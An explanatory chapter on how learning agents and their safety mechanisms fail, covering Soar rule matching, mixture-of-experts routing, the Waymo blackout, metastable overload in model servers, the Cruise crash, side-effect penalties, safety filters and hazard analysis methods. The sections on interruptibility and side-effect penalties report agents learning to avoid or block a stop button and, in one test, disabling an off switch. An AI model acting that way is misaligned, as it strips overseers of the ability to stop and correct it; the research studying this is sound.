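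*Eliminating Expensive Chunks by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe and Rosenbloom, 1989) uses the Grid task to show how much matching a learned rule can require. Each point on a grid is connected to four neighbours, and Soar has to find a path four moves long. With some guidance, it considers four possible moves at each step, or 16 in all. It then learns a rule that applies whenever any path of length four connects the current position to the goal. To check this rule, Soar follows every path from the current position, which takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches. Soar can use what it knows to guide its ordinary search, but it cannot control this matching.

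Their solution restricts what the rules can express. Each point has separate links up, down, left and right, instead of one label, "connected to", that covers all four neighbours. The learned rule then describes one particular path, such as up, right, up, right, and takes only four partial matches to check. It applies to fewer situations, so Soar needs 25 such rules to cover what the general rule covered. All four problem tasks still became between 3 and 9 times faster with learning, whereas three of them had become slower with the unrestricted rules.

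Another remedy is forgetting. In 1988, Steven Minton identified the wider difficulty as the utility problem, in which learned knowledge takes more time to use than it saves. Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, ran Soar on long series of problems and found that in three of their test domains it never used about half of its learned rules. They then deleted any rule unused for 5,000 decision cycles. In ten pairs of runs with a simulated tank, Soar solved its problems in significantly less total time with forgetting than without it.

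Deleting learned rules is fairly safe in Soar because the original knowledge remains, so the system can work out a lost rule again. But a rule for a rare emergency may go unused for a long time and be deleted, and the agent would then have to rebuild it during the emergency, when it has the least time. Deleting unused rules also fails to remove rules that take a lot of computation but are used often.

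### Experts that never get chosen

A mixture-of-experts language model limits computation by running only a small part of its network for each token. A component called the router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token and learn from it.

This creates positive feedback during training. An expert that starts with slightly higher scores receives more tokens, improves faster and becomes a better choice for later tokens. An expert that receives few tokens improves little, so the router rarely chooses it. Such experts still take up memory but contribute little to the model. Uneven routing also wastes processor time if each expert runs on its own processor. With eight experts, one that receives half of all tokens has four times its even share, and the other seven processors have to wait for it to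 finish.

Developers have often countered this with a balancing loss, an extra term in the training objective. In a common version, which Google used for its Switch Transformer in 2021, the term is

α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the term. If the probabilities match the shares, the sum multiplied by N is 1 for perfectly even routing among eight experts. It is about 2.3 if one expert takes half of the tokens and the others share the rest equally.

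The balancing loss penalizes a popular expert whether it became popular through a lucky start or through skill. If most of a batch is computer code, the best routing may well be uneven, and the loss pulls the router away from it. A large α therefore interferes with learning to predict text, but a small one may not prevent starvation.

Bias adjustment balances the load across experts without adding a term to the objective. The router gives each expert a bias bᵢ and selects experts by score plus bias. After each training step, bᵢ rises by a small fixed amount if the expert received less than its even share and falls by the same amount if it received more, so the method is a form of integral control. Suppose one expert scores 0.60 for a certain kind of token and is always selected, while another scores 0.50 and never is. With adjustments of 0.001, the gap closes by 0.002 per step, and the second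 expert overtakes the first after 51 steps. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the original scores still determine how much each one contributes to the output.

The biases aren't part of the objective, so they don't pull the network's weights in a competing direction. Like any method that enforces balance, they can still send a token to an expert that suits it less well.

Developers were using both approaches in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used bias adjustment for most of its training, along with a very weak balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 also used bias adjustment. Alibaba kept a balancing loss for its Qwen3 models but calculated it over the whole batch, so a single text could rely heavily on a few experts as long as the batch was balanced.

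### The San Francisco blackout

Agents also compete for people's time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally requests confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The sudden rise in requests caused a backlog and late replies, which added to the congestion.

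Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at intersections, and tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. The mayor said the city had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a blackout raises demand to 40. The queue grows by 20 cars a minute and reaches 300 after 15 minutes. A car that joins then waits 15 minutes, even though answering its request takes no longer than usual.

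Such a team could seem to have more than enough staff before a blackout. If demand normally averages 10 requests a minute and the cars run into difficulties independently, demand exceeds 20 requests in only about one minute in 600. In a blackout, every car meets dark traffic lights at once, so the difficulties are no longer independent. Normal operations and tests of one car at a time would therefore give almost no warning.

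The order in which remote staff answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival could send replies to cars that have no room to move. Writing before Waymo explained the delays, Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make them longer than a staff shortage alone would. He and other experts also considered a loss of mobile-phone service as a possible cause. In its explanation, Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog and didn't mention the phone network.

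Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages. After the larger outage, it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the invented example, halving the requests would stop the queue from growing without extra staff, but it would also mean fewer human checks when the streets are unusually difficult.

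### Overload that outlasts its cause

If demand in the example falls to 10 requests a minute when the power returns, and each car sends only one request, the 300 waiting requests clear in 30 minutes. But waiting cars might instead repeat their requests every 5 minutes, and staff might answer the repeats too because they can't tell them from new requests. With a 15-minute wait, each car would then send three requests before it got a reply, so ten cars a minute would produce 30 requests a minute, and the queue would keep growing after the blackout ended. If the wait were less than 5 minutes, the same cars would produce only 10 requests a minute. Nothing in Waymo's account indicates that its cars repeated their requests, but many computer systems resend requests that go unanswered.

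Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Receive livelock, by contrast, ends when fewer packets arrive. Brooker (2021) thought the paper overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

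*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why operators accept the risk, using the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90 per cent of requests lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. The service could avoid this danger by accepting only 300 requests a second, but then the cache would not increase capacity.

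Huang and his co-authors searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers recovered by shedding load directly, for example by dropping requests. Companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents, so a typical metastable failure is probably shorter. Some reports were also too vague to confirm a sustaining effect.

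Overload can also sustain itself without retries. At Twitter, a load test lengthened the queue of jobs in a core service. The waiting jobs filled memory, so the software spent more time clearing memory, which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue further. The success rate kept falling even after operators reduced the load to its earlier level, and recovered only when they restarted the service.

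### When agents overload their own server

In 2026, two groups of researchers produced metastable failures in servers that run language models. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, simulated agents that call a model, use a tool and then call the model again with the whole transcript so far. The server keeps in memory its intermediate results for earlier parts of the transcript. In the middle of a session, processing the prompt takes about 0.15 seconds if those results are still in memory and about 2 seconds if the server has had to discard them.

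Memory had room for about 18 average sessions, and a healthy server usually had around 10 in progress. Huang and Liu ran pairs of servers with identical arrivals, except that one server in each pair received extra sessions for 5 minutes. In 9 of 12 pairs, only the server that received the extra sessions became persistently degraded, and it stayed that way until the end of the 90-minute run. Both servers became persistently degraded in two pairs, and neither did in one.

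The burst pushed the number of sessions beyond what memory could hold. The server then discarded each transcript's results before the agent's next call and had to recompute them. This slowed every session, so more sessions overlapped and competed for the same memory. New sessions added about 0.88 calls a second. The server could handle up to 1.27 calls a second with the stored results but only about 0.4 without them, so it could no longer catch up, even though it had handled the same load before the burst.

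Further tests support this explanation. When storage between calls was switched off and the load was low enough for the server to handle without it, a burst created a backlog that then shrank. For servers that had collapsed at a slightly higher arrival rate, Huang and Liu calculated that the backlog could shrink only if new sessions fell below about 32 per cent of that rate. In their tests, the backlog stayed roughly level even at 25 per cent.

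Limiting new sessions restored few collapsed servers (one of seven by one count in the paper, two of eight by another), because the sessions already admitted were enough to fill memory. Pausing some of those sessions between calls, so that the rest fit in memory, restored every collapsed server within 6 minutes. The evidence is strongest for the small model tested. A larger model, running sessions modelled on real coding agents, sometimes degraded without any burst.

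In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated the effect of retries on a server. Clients sent calls at 60 per cent of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. A client gave up on a call after 120 seconds and could retry it three times, so the load of 60 per cent would become 240 per cent if every call needed four attempts. Without retries, service recovered 8 to 9 minutes after the burst. With retries, the server delivered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst.

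Cancelling the server's work on abandoned calls did not restore service in any run, though clients received results for 12 to 38 per cent of the later calls. In the model that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, a retry typically reached the front of the queue less than half a second before its deadline. The server began reading the prompt, the client gave up, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Between 79 and 85 per cent of the prompt text the server processed was for calls it later cancelled. The server's standard counter missed a third to a half of the prompt processing because it recorded a prompt only once the first word of the answer appeared, so an operator relying on it would have underestimated the server's workload.

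Two other remedies restored service when cancellation was off. A retry budget blocked retries once they exceeded 10 per cent of first attempts, but many calls from the burst then never got an answer. Coalescing attached each retry to the work already under way for the same call, so the retry added no work. With coalescing, every call from the burst onwards got an answer, although some answers were late.

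Coalescing stopped working when combined with immediate cancellation, which destroyed the unfinished work before the retry could connect to it. Delaying cancellation by 10 seconds gave the retry time to arrive, and service recovered. A retry budget with cancellation delivered more of the later calls within 120 seconds than coalescing with delayed cancellation did, but it did not deliver every call from the burst. Coalescing with delayed cancellation would therefore be better for an agent that can't continue its task without an answer.

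## Safety mechanisms that create new hazards

Designers add some mechanisms purely for safety, such as an emergency manoeuvre, a stop button or a filter that blocks dangerous actions. These mechanisms also change what an agent does and what it learns, so they can cause harm of their own.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators afterwards, the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and Cruise (2024) published both reports.

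| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, travelling at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again |
| 5.8 | A check on its wheels triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

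The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour because it was trying to pull over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was meant to minimize safety risks and disruption after a collision. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay put, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

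The software inferred the point of impact from the woman's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the laser sensors it relied on detected only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact and pulled over, instead of registering a frontal impact and making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the pull-over rule, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Exponent named the misread impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no hardware or software fault that had contributed, so the pull-over rule worked as designed.

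Another safety mechanism limited the harm. The woman's body held back the car's left rear wheel, and the software stopped the car when that wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option. He argues that a car that has probably hit someone should not move again without permission from remote staff. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again, and was already pulling over when staff connected to it, within 5 seconds of the impact. Waiting for permission would probably have prevented the dragging,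 but it would also leave cars standing in traffic whenever staff were slow to answer, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and said an update would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the US road-safety regulator closed its investigation (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

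### What an agent learns from being stopped

A stop button can have side effects too, if the agent learns from what happens when someone presses it. Suppose the delivery robot can reach the mail room through the lobby, for an undiscounted reward of 10, or by a longer route, for a reward of 6. On half of its trips through the lobby, the receptionist overrides its choice and makes it turn back, so it earns nothing.

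Sarsa, the method behind the circling cyclist, learns from the action the agent actually takes next. In the lobby that action is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so entering the lobby looks worth 5, and the robot learns to take the longer route. Q-learning bases its target on the best action available in the lobby, which is to carry on. Carrying on is worth 10 whether or not the receptionist allows it, so the robot keeps using the lobby and letting her turn it back.

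The Sarsa robot has learned to avoid the receptionist. If it could also block her button, doing so would raise the value of the lobby from 5 to 10. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016) describes this danger and presents a result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from learning a policy that would be optimal without any further interruptions. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa needs a small change to have it. The changed version computes its target from the action its own policy would have chosen, instead of the one the receptionist imposed, which returns the value of the lobby to 10.

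The proof for Q-learning describes what the agent learns in the limit, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that people therefore can't interrupt the agent all the time, although the probability of an interruption may approach 1. It adds that the result can fail when several agents learn together, even if each would be safely interruptible alone. Suppose a second robot often follows the first through the lobby. It may learn to avoid the lobby because the first keeps turning round in front of it, even though nobody has ever interrupted the second robot.

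*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that Q-learning is indifferent to an interruption only when the interruption overrides the agent's action. If the receptionist instead switches the robot off after it has chosen to carry on, the robot records that carrying on earned nothing. The average value of carrying on then falls to 5, and Q-learning avoids the lobby just as Sarsa does. Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimization, also need modification to be safely interruptible.

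Results about how an agent behaves in the limit of endless training also give little assurance over a short training period. If the receptionist turns the robot back on 99 of every 100 visits, the robot can learn what lies beyond the lobby on only one of them. And the proof concerns only what an agent learns from the interruptions themselves. It doesn't cover an agent that reads about the button in a manual and works out that blocking it would help finish its task.

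### Penalties for changing the environment

Some designers penalize an agent for changing its surroundings, to prevent damage that they didn't think to list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has reached, and s′ is the baseline, a state that represents an undisturbed environment. The deviation d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A poor choice of baseline can make harmful behaviour optimal even when β stays constant, so these penalties can go wrong without the oscillation that troubles constraint penalties.

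The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Amodei and colleagues had warned of this fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

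An inaction baseline represents what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the incentive to interfere with the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway and the agent receives no penalty when that happens. But this baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In a second test, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. An intact vase then counts as a deviation from the baseline, in which the vase breaks. If the penalty for that deviation is 1 per step and 17 steps remain, leaving the vase in safety brings a total penalty of 17. Putting it back on the belt soon ends the penalties, and the agent keeps its 50. The agent therefore has an incentive to undo its useful work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

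A stepwise baseline fixes this by comparing the agent's state with what would have happened if it had done nothing in the last step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns its reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent has no incentive to put it back.

| Fault | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Interference: preventing changes that others make | Comparison with the starting state | Comparison with inaction |
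| Offsetting: undoing the useful result | Comparison with inaction since the start | Comparison with inaction in the last step |
| Missing delayed damage, such as a vase placed on a belt | Comparison of present states only | Simulating what follows from both states |
| Treating large and small damage alike | Asking only whether the baseline is still reachable | Averaging the loss of access over all states |

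The last remedy in the table is relative reachability, a measure Krakovna and colleagues propose. They tested it and the alternatives with a Q-learning agent, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, its sushi score fell to 0. With the inaction baseline and a version of the measure that discounts states that take longer to reach, its vase score fell to 0. In both cases, the penalty caused harm that the agent mostly avoided without it. The stepwise baseline did well in both tests.

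A penalty can also pass such a test because it has no effect on the agent's behavior. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, didn't cause interference when the baseline was the starting state. The belt had already moved, so the agent could never return to that state, and the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

Krakovna and colleagues found another way to prevent offsetting with the inaction baseline, which is to penalize only lost options and ignore how long the agent would need to regain them. Taking the vase off the belt then incurs no penalty, because the agent could put it back. But in a test with an off switch, this penalty led the agent to disable the switch. When the penalty also counted gained options, the agent left the switch alone but put the vase back on the belt.

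The stepwise baseline has its own weakness when doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline crash would spill it too. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might conclude the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would need a different one for each task. The experiments also used tiny grids and relied on a perfect simulator of what would happen without the agent, which a robot in a real building doesn't have.

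### When a filter corrects the agent

A safety filter checks the actions an agent proposes and replaces any that are too dangerous. One common kind uses a control barrier function, which scores how far the agent is from an unsafe state. The filter chooses the action that is closest to the proposed one without letting the score fall too fast.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches the top of a staircase and proposes to drive straight on. The filter makes it turn left instead, and it delivers its parcel and receives a reward of 10. If the learning algorithm credits that reward to the proposed action, the robot learns that driving straight on at the stairs is worth 10, and it would fall if the filter were removed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends training the value function on the action that the filter executed.

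With this correction, the robot learns that turning left is worth 10. It still learns nothing about driving straight on, because the filter always blocks that action and so prevents the bad experiences that would have taught the robot to avoid the stairs. If its initial estimate for driving straight on was 12, the robot will keep proposing that action.

Training with a safety filter can produce an agent that depends on it. *CBF-RL* (2025) tested this in more than 1,000 randomly generated environments. Agents trained with only a filter performed well with it but markedly worse without it. Agents trained with both the filter and an additional reward term for safety consistently performed well without the filter. The agent can learn from the extra term which proposed actions are dangerous, but the term also becomes part of the objective and can compete with the task.

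Other experiments suggest that an agent may come to need less correction without such a term. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a simulated car that learned to drift while a filter corrected its actions. The filter made large corrections early in training and fewer later on, and the car learned faster with it. But a low number of corrections doesn't prove that an agent can act safely without the filter, because a single uncorrected action at the top of a staircase can cause a fall. To find out, a designer would have to switch the filter off in a simulator.

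An agent's dependence on a safety filter does no harm if the filter always stays on and works. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter need not lower an agent's final performance if the filter keeps the agent safe and is permissive enough. In its experiments, agents trained this way matched or outperformed agents trained without safety limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the agent learns strategies that avoid needless corrections.

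*FAITH* (2026) goes further and deliberately credits the proposed action when it updates the policy. This makes sense if the filter counts as part of the environment, because proposing to drive straight on at the stairs does lead to a delivery as long as the filter is there. That estimate becomes dangerously wrong if an engineer removes the filter or one of its sensors fails. *FAITH* trains its filter separately and keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments to train it on, because the filter would otherwise have fewer examples of danger to learn from as the agent's behavior improved.

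The choice between these methods therefore depends mainly on whether the filter will be permanent. If designers expect to remove or loosen it, the evidence from *CBF-RL* favours also teaching the agent about danger. If they plan to keep it, they can leave safety to the filter, but the filter must then be as reliable as the whole agent has to be.

### Do added safeguards make a system safer?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however many safeguards their designers add. Their parts interact in ways that nobody expects (interactive complexity), and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to understand and stop them (tight coupling). A new safeguard adds parts and therefore interactions, so it may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

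Backup systems can also add such interactions. NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft whose control computer ran two versions of its software, so that one could take over if the other failed. All the software problems found in the tests came from errors in managing this redundancy.

Critics reply that Perrow generalized too far from redundancy, which is only one way to make a system safer. Designers can also remove interactions between components or give people more time to respond. Perrow himself thought better organization and technology had done this for air traffic control.

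Layers of protection often work even when they are not fully independent. Suppose each of two safeguards fails in 1 in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a dirty camera that both use, both fail in about 1 in 930. That is far more often than if they were independent, but still only about a tenth as often as one safeguard alone.

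The Cruise car had safeguards of both kinds. The pull-over manoeuvre moved a heavy vehicle, began before anyone could check it, and relied on the same faulty tracking that had lost the woman. Perrow's argument applies well to this kind of safeguard. The wheel check used different evidence and could only stop the car, so it could help even though the tracking had failed. Layers work less well if one safeguard depends on another working, as when Uber's software withheld braking and relied on an operator who wasn't watching the road.

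Stopping isn't always safe, so designers have to weigh the harm a safeguard prevents against the harm it causes. Suppose a car would have one serious crash per million trips without a certain safeguard. The safeguard prevents 0.9 of these crashes but causes 0.2 new ones by acting when it shouldn't, so it prevents 0.7 crashes per million trips overall. If engineers then improve the car until it would crash only once in 10 million trips without the safeguard, the same safeguard prevents only 0.09 crashes per million trips and still causes 0.2, so it now adds 0.11 overall.

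## Hazard analysis at the design stage

Designers can weigh the harm a safeguard causes only after they have thought of it. Hazard analysis means listing, from a description of a design, the ways a system could injure people or fail at its task. It can begin before anyone builds or trains the system, when the design is still easy to change.

Engineers commonly use three methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each component could fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they consider how the system could deviate from its intended operation. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they consider when each command in the system would be unsafe. The three methods reveal different problems when applied to the same simple rule.

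### Twelve robots and three chargers

Suppose a building has 12 delivery robots and three chargers, and each robot returns to charge when its battery falls below 20 per cent. A working robot uses 10 per cent of its battery an hour, and a charger restores 40 per cent an hour. A robot with a full battery therefore works for 8 hours and then charges for 2. On average, 2.4 of the 12 robots are charging at any time, so three chargers seem enough.

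### Components that fail

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes FMEA as a bottom-up method built around a table. An analyst lists the ways each component could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. Part of the table for the charging rule might look like this, with invented scores.

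| Component and failure | Effect | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|
| Battery gauge reads 10 points too high | Robot turns back at 10 per cent and may run flat | 7 × 3 × 6 = 126 |
| Charging contacts are dirty | Robot occupies a charger for longer | 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 |
| Charger supplies no current | Robot waits without charging | 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 |
| Charger catches fire | People may be hurt | 10 × 1 × 4 = 40 |

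The table is useful for choosing parts and planning maintenance. But the ranking needs care, because multiplying the scores gives a fire the same priority as a charger without power.

The analysis also covers little of what can happen when every part works. A thorough analyst might list "all occupied" as a cause of "no charger available", but the table starts from failures of individual parts, and an occupied charger has not failed. Combinations of failures are also hard to cover. A design with 50 components and four failure modes for each needs 200 rows, and checking every pair of failures would take another 19,900.

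### Deviations from the plan

Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants. A team goes through a design part by part and combines a short list of guide words with the quantities and actions in each part. For "more" and "flow", for example, the team discusses what could increase the flow in a pipe and what would happen then. A team that examines the charging rule might produce these entries.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
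|---|---|---|
| More | The charger supplies more current than the battery can take | The robot has a new type of battery |
| Less | The battery holds less energy than the gauge suggests | The battery has aged |
| Early | The robot turns back with plenty of energy left | Cold lowers the gauge reading |
| Late | The robot turns back well below 20 per cent | It finishes a long delivery first |
| Reverse | The battery discharges while the robot is docked | The onboard computer uses more power than the charger supplies |

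The words "early" and "late" prompt the analyst to consider timing, which they could easily overlook in a table of component failures. The robot can return late without any fault, since a robot that finishes its current delivery before obeying the rule may be working exactly as its designers intended.

What a HAZOP team finds depends heavily on what it combines with each guide word. "More current" leads to overheating, while "more arrivals" would lead to a queue at the chargers. The team could find the queue only if someone thinks of the number of arrivals as a quantity that can vary. The meetings also take several experts' time, and a team that examines one part at a time may miss an effect that arises between parts.

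### Commands that are unsafe in context

Thomas divides STPA into four steps. In the first, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses might be an injury and a failed urgent delivery. One hazard, H1, is that a robot runs out of charge away from a charger, where it could block an escape route. Another, H2, is that too few robots are available for urgent deliveries. A broken gauge could cause H1, but it is not itself a hazard, because a hazard is a state of the whole system.

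In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system command which others and what information they get back. The charging rule commands the robot's motors and receives the gauge reading. It receives nothing from the chargers or the other robots, so it cannot take a queue into account. The analyst can see this gap in the diagram before considering any accidents.

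The third step is to look for unsafe control actions by considering four ways in which each command could lead to a hazard.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example with the command "return to charge" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A robot at 25 per cent carries on, although it needs 30 per cent to get back from a distant wing | H1 |
| Given | All 12 robots turn back together just before the busiest hour | H2 |
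| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | A robot turns back after others have filled the chargers, with too little energy to wait | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A robot leaves the charger as soon as its battery rises above the threshold | H2 |

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), a guideline that adapts STPA to AI, lists five parts of a complete entry, all taken from the original method: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most for the charging rule, because "return to charge" is usually harmless.

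In the last step, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose that all 12 robots start work at 8 in the morning with full batteries and use energy at the same rate, so they all fall to 20 per cent at 4 in the afternoon. Three start charging and nine wait. If a waiting robot uses 4 per cent an hour, the second group of three starts charging after 2 hours and the third group after a little over 4 hours. The last three robots would have to wait more than six and a half hours, but their batteries run out after five. The average of 2.4 robots charging was correct, but planning around it meant assuming that the robots would arrive at different times.

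The fourth row of the table leads to another problem, because the rule doesn't specify when a robot should leave the charger. If it leaves at 21 per cent, it can drive for 6 minutes before its battery drops to 20. If the mail room is 6 minutes away, the robot turns round as it arrives and never delivers anything. It keeps crossing its threshold, like an oscillating controller, even though the gauge, charger and software all work.

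A designer could make robots stay at the charger until they reach 80 per cent, which stops the switching but lengthens the queue. Giving robots with urgent parcels priority at the chargers would protect those deliveries but could leave the other robots without enough energy. The analyst therefore has to repeat the steps after each design change.

STPA takes a lot of work even for a small system. Rismani and her co-authors suggest starting with a diagram of four or five commands and expect two to five causal scenarios for each unsafe action. Five commands and four types of unsafe action give 20 combinations, and if each produces one unsafe action, the analyst has 40 to 100 scenarios to examine. The four questions don't show how likely each scenario is.

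STPA also misses whatever the analyst leaves out of the diagram. An analyst who draws one robot and one charger will probably not think of 12 robots arriving together. An invented example like this one can't show how often real teams would find the problem, because whoever invents it already knows what the problem is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Its MCAS software moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor. On both flights, the sensor's readings were far too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down, as designed.

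One MCAS activation could move the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could interrupt it and move the tailplane back with switches on their control columns. But five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could activate again if the sensor still showed a large angle. If the pilots undid only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, five activations would leave the tailplane as far out of position as one uncorrected activation. On the first of the two flights, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter.

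According to a September 2019 NTSB report, Boeing assumed in its hazard assessment that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted activation and counter it with the control column, the trim switches and, if necessary, a memorized procedure. Boeing rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tailplane as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the same sensor fault also made the control column vibrate and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to identify the tailplane problem among several alarms. In its assessment, Boeing also did not account for MCAS resetting after each correction, so it treated a movement that could recur as a single event.

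In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of NASA experts and aviation regulators from several countries, reported that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

The faulty sensor belongs in an FMEA table, but the repeated movement came from the design. STPA would have required an analyst to consider what happens if MCAS pushes the nose down when it shouldn't, or for too long, and that question leads naturally to the reset. STPA still might not have prevented the crashes. The pilots would have appeared in the diagram as controllers, and an analyst who shared Boeing's assumption about them could have concluded that they would correct each activation in time.

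### Comparing the methods on the same system

In a controlled experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared FMEA and STPA with fault tree analysis, in which an analyst starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Their 21 students analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. All had experience with embedded software, and each received step-by-step instructions and paper templates.

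The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with the other methods, but it took them longer. They found the three methods about equally applicable, understandable and easy to use. The experiment counted requirements rather than accidents prevented, so the longer list may include requirements of little importance. The ranking might also differ for engineers with years of practice in one method.

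An earlier comparison, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarize, applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake, the worked example in a standard aerospace safety process that includes both FMEA and fault trees. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. But Leveson, who developed STPA, led the comparison, so a replication by analysts with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

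Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on AI systems that generate images from text. They judged that STPA made the search for harm more structured and took better account of hazards in how a company organizes its work. They don't support this judgement with a count of what each method found, and they then built their guideline on STPA.

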